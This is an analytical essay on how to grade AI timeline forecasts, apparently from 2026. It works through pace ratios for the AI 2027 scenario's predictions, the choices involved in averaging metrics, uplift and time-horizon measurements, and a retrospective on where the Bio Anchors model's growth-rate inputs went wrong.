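A forecast for a single future date can barely be scored until that date is near. In August 2026, Kokotajlo and Halstead both gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, although their medians are 14 months apart. If it has not arrived by then, both will have given that outcome a 90% chance, so the result will not favour either forecast. Lifland and colleagues give Lifland's median as January 2030. If there is still no Automated Coder in April 2030, Lifland will have given that outcome a chance of almost 50% and Kokotajlo 10%. That result would favour Lifland by nearly five to one, but it would come years too late to help anyone choose between their forecasts.

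Most timeline models also predict quantities that people can measure along the way, such as time horizon, uplift, revenue and compute. To score these predictions, the AI Futures Project writes down a detailed trajectory, waits, checks whether events are roughly following it, and then makes its forecast faster or slower to match. This method requires a trajectory recorded beforehand, which matters most for models like Kwa's, which he thinks nobody can test on past data.

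### Recording the path

The scenario *AI 2027* contains such a path. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) lists several of the scenario's values for 2026, and the grader has to make a decision about each one.

| Quantity | Value in the scenario for 2026 | What the grader has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup of AI software research | 1.9-fold by the end of the year | Nobody can observe it directly |
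| Leading company's annualized revenue | $55 billion | Which company counts as the leader |
| Leading company's valuation | $2.5 trillion | Funding rounds or secondary-market prices |
| 80% time horizon | About three working weeks by the end of the year | METR has no tasks that long |

The valuation shows how easily a record becomes ambiguous. When a reader of the blog Second Thoughts asked about the $2.5 trillion valuation, Lifland replied that the scenario depicts $3 trillion for December 2026. The reader also used only valuations that companies had confirmed, while Lifland trusted the secondary markets more. A usable record therefore includes the value, the exact date and the data source that will be used to score it.

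### The pace ratio for one metric

The grading expresses each result as a pace. If the measured value at date $t$ is $x$, and the predicted path starts at $t_0$ and reaches $x$ at date $t^*(x)$, a natural definition is

$$\text{pace} = \frac{t^*(x) - t_0}{t - t_0}$$

Suppose the predicted time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months, reaching 8 hours after a year. If the measured horizon after a year is only 4 hours, which was predicted for month 8, the pace is 8/12, or 67%, of the predicted pace. Dividing 4 by 8 would give 50%, which compares the levels but doesn't measure the delay.

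OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months later. OpenAI had reached that valuation by October, after about six months. Its valuation therefore grew at 33% to 50% of the predicted pace, depending on the day in June used for the scenario. The Project's own figure was 44%.

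Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was slower still. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The score rose 2.5 points instead of 13, which is 19% of the predicted pace if progress is assumed to be linear.

The result also depends on which prediction the grader uses. METR's measured 80% horizons were moving at 1.04 times the pace of a typical *AI 2027* model run that reaches the superhuman coder in March 2027. They were moving at 0.66 times the pace shown in the mistaken graph that the group originally published.

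### Combining the metrics

The February 2026 grading covered 15 numerical predictions for 2025, seven of them about compute. The AI Futures Project averaged within categories first so that compute would not dominate the result, because it is fairly sure how much compute companies will have but much less sure what capability that compute will produce. This method gave a pace of 58% to 66%, which the group summarizes as roughly 65%.

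To turn a pace into a date, the Project starts on 1 April 2025 (2025.25) and places the scenario's Automated Coder at the beginning of 2027:

$$\text{AC date} = 2025.25 + \frac{2027 - 2025.25}{\text{pace}}$$

The scenario takes 21 months to reach that point. At 75% of that pace, it would take 28 months, ending at the start of August 2027, which the Project describes as "mid-2027". The next table applies the formula to each way of combining the February results.

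| Method | Pace | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Categories, lowest result | 58% | April 2028 |
| Categories, highest result | 66% | November 2027 |
| Mean of the 15 predictions | 75% | August 2027 |
| Median of the 15 predictions | 84% | May 2027 |

The choice of average moves the date by 11 months on the same evidence, and the choice of metrics can move it further. For example, scores of 19% for SWE-bench, 17% for uplift, 80% for revenue and valuation together, 104% for time horizon and an assumed 100% for compute, which the Project called mostly on pace, average 64%. Leaving out uplift raises the average to 76%, and leaving out SWE-bench as well raises it to 95%. Keeping all five but scoring time horizon against the mistaken graph gives an average of 56%. The four averages give dates from February 2027 to May 2028.

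The formula also assumes that the pace so far will last. In February, the Project expected compute and staff to grow more slowly, and used the AI Futures Model to allow for this. A constant 65% pace would put the period from full coding automation to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. The adjustment moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The August calculation of mid-2027 does not allow for a slowdown.

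### The second grading

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, which gives dates from March to October 2027. The rise from 65% is hard to interpret because the group had changed the set of predictions. It removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, and it stopped grading the compute of the largest Chinese company for lack of data. Dropping expired predictions is sensible, but removing SWE-bench probably raised the average because its result was among the worst.

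If we nevertheless take both figures at face value, progress sped up more than the rise from 65% to 75% suggests, because each figure is an average from the start. At 65%, the nine months to the end of 2025 covered 5.9 months of the scenario. At 75%, the 16½ months to mid-August 2026 covered 12.4 months. The last 7½ months therefore covered 6.5 months of the scenario, a pace of 87%.

The group's largest numerical miss was the public salience of AI. The survey it had chosen as the measure showed no increase at all, although the authors think people do pay more attention to AI than a year earlier and wonder whether they picked a poor measure. Several descriptive predictions also failed:

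- The scenario has China merging its AI projects and making compute a national priority by mid-2026. The authors think they would have heard if this had happened.
- Its leading company has security good enough to stop criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees. The authors doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI deserve that rating, because neither is secure against current AI agents.
- Its leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In early 2026, the authors put the real lead among American companies at two months or less.

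The scenario was more accurate about the gap between China and the United States in AI. It placed the best Chinese models about six months behind, and an estimate based on the Epoch Capabilities Index puts the gap at seven months.

Descriptive predictions are harder to grade than numerical ones. The authors predicted in the scenario that companies would update their models "frequently", and they counted this as correct. One reader had taken the word to mean daily or weekly retraining and would have given the prediction a B or B-minus. The authors acknowledge that some of the other statements they marked as correct were already true when they published the scenario.

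### A starting value that was too high

The 17% for uplift is the lowest ratio and needs the most careful interpretation. AI Futures Project members say they wrote *AI 2027* before METR published its finding that AI tools had slowed developers down. They later lowered their estimate of what uplift had been in early 2025, so their estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of the year.

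Suppose a model estimates current uplift at 1.10 and predicts that it will reach 1.30 in ten months, but later evidence suggests that it rose from 1.00 to 1.12. Measured from the model's starting point, uplift gained 0.02 of the predicted 0.20, a pace of 10%. Measured from the corrected starting point, it gained 0.12, a pace of 60%. The 10% figure results partly from the error in the starting estimate, not just slow progress, so extrapolating from it would put full automation far too late.

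Such a figure is easy to misread. The post on Second Thoughts called uplift the most important part of the forecast and said it had reached only 17% of the predicted value. Kokotajlo replied that the slope was similar to what the group had expected but the whole line was lower. Lifland wrote that progress was "17% slower" than predicted, which would mean 83% of the predicted pace. His wording is probably a slip, because a year-end value close to the original starting value implies a pace near zero.

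By November, the same quantity appeared to be ahead of schedule. METR had found that progress at Anthropic was 1.9 times as fast as before and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase, so AI alone would have made progress $1 + 0.8 \times 0.9$, or about 1.7, times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of the scenario, or about 126% of the scenario's pace since April 2025.

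METR's estimate of 1.7 for November covers all progress, including the part that comes from more compute, while the 1.9 that the scenario reaches by the end of the year covers software research alone. At the growth rates in Kwa's note, 2.6-fold a year for compute and 5-fold for software, overall progress can be 1.7 times as fast only if software improves 2.1 times as fast, which is already above the scenario's 1.9. But METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3, which implies about 1.5 for software, well behind the scenario.

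The November estimate can also be used to score the AI Futures Model, which had published probabilities for this quantity. Less than three months earlier, even the version with Kokotajlo's values had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of 1.7 or more by that month. If a rival model had given it a 20% chance, this one measurement would favor the rival by at least five to one. Greenblatt, forecasting without the model, did no better. According to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

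By contrast, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* predicts. This does not directly contradict the score of 1.04 for time horizon, which used METR's tasks. But it is evidence against treating METR's tasks as a measure of ordinary research work, an assumption that forecasters need if they rely on the time-horizon anchor.

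### What Bio Anchors got wrong

Bio Anchors can be tested over a longer period. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, draws on a comparison of its inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra was close on how fast companies would raise their spending and computation would get cheaper, but she didn't account for companies also training their models for longer. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at 30% a year, while the measured rate was about 200%.

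Cotra's main evidence was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She lowered this rate because she expected slower progress on tasks that researchers could not directly optimize. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for about 30% of the error and the evidence for the rest. Later research found that the measured rate varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and image classification was an easy task.

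A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Astral Codex Ten puts AGI about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute away, with expected growth of 3.6-fold a year and measured growth of 10.7-fold. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, the re-run of the Full Takeoff Model, puts expected growth at about 2.5-fold, so the table uses both expected rates. The calculation assumes constant growth from 2020, which neither original model did.

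| Inputs | Years if expected growth was 3.6-fold | Years if it was 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| As expected | 22 | 30 |
| Algorithmic progress corrected | 13 | 16 |
| All growth rates corrected | 12 | 12 |

Correcting one input, algorithmic progress, removes most of the error in either case. Cotra had written that she spent less time on it than on any other main component. The model used a single value for this input, so a formal sensitivity analysis of the published ranges would not have singled it out. The report put the chance of a date as early as today's typical forecast below 10%.

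The retrospective can score only the growth rates, because the other half of the model, how much computation AGI requires, can't be tested until AGI exists. Alexander argues that the six hypotheses turned out well because the extreme ones cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes this, arguing that the requirement was the hard part and the report got it badly wrong. Nobody can settle this yet, and a forecaster who updates the growth rates is still using the old estimate of the requirement.

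A better input also might not have produced a better forecast. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure may have largely fixed the final date in advance. If Cotra had entered faster algorithmic progress, she might have raised another parameter until the date sounded reasonable again. The reader did not claim to know which explanation is right.

### Forecasts made without a timeline model

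A model's score is more informative when compared with the score of someone who predicted the same quantity by another method. Forecasters in one survey expected SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of 2025, and it reached 81%. They expected the AI companies' combined revenue to be about half of what it was. *AI 2027* also overestimated the benchmark result, but it predicted $18 billion for OpenAI's revenue, close to the actual $20 billion.

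Cotra answered that survey too. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, she describes her predictions as somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. She made new predictions in January 2026, and the blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by early March her forecast for the 50% time horizon already looked too low. The scenario's forecasts therefore share their benchmark error with forecasts made without a model, and their advantage on revenue is based on one number.

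Errors in benchmark forecasts are weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI found that people who expected it before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores, so low scores are stronger evidence against their timelines than against other people's. Forecasters as a group predicted scores that were too high, but Epoch AI does not think this should change their views much.

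Comparing arrival dates is harder because panels and forecasting platforms ask about different milestones. For example, the Metaculus question on the first general AI system also requires a robot that can assemble a model car. An Automated Coder doesn't need that skill, so a Metaculus date several years after the AI Futures Model's date for an Automated Coder could be consistent with the model.

Changes in forecast dates are also weak evidence. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, experts grew sceptical of early dates during 2025, then in early 2026 many suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later and then earlier over the same period. Both groups were reacting to the same new AI models, so their agreement adds little to the evidence from those models.

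### Few results and interested graders

The 15 predictions share causes, so they provide less evidence than 15 independent predictions would. One construction boom affects all seven compute predictions, and investors' enthusiasm affects both valuation and spending. If half the variance of each result comes from causes that all 15 share, together they provide as much evidence as $15/(1 + 14 \times 0.5)$, or about two, independent results. Adding a second scenario with a different date would help more than adding ten metrics, because the same events could then fit one scenario better than the other.

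The people who grade *AI 2027* also wrote it. They chose the categories, decided which predictions had expired and estimated uplift. They explain these choices openly, and Kokotajlo thinks they were harsh on themselves about uplift. Outsiders can check the revenue and benchmark results against public data, but not the uplift estimate. METR's study is more independent, though Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic while depending on its cooperation. The four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which decided how much of their evidence to publish.

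AIs may also reach the top score on some tests just when the predictions begin to differ. Their scores then give only a lower limit on the pace, and the grader should record them as "at least". A run of the old *AI 2027* model at the scenario's speed predicts an 80% horizon of about 120 working hours for the end of 2026. The AI Futures Model, adjusted to follow the same scenario, predicts about a year of work, or 2,000 hours. METR's longest tasks take less than 30 hours, so its current suite cannot show which prediction is closer.
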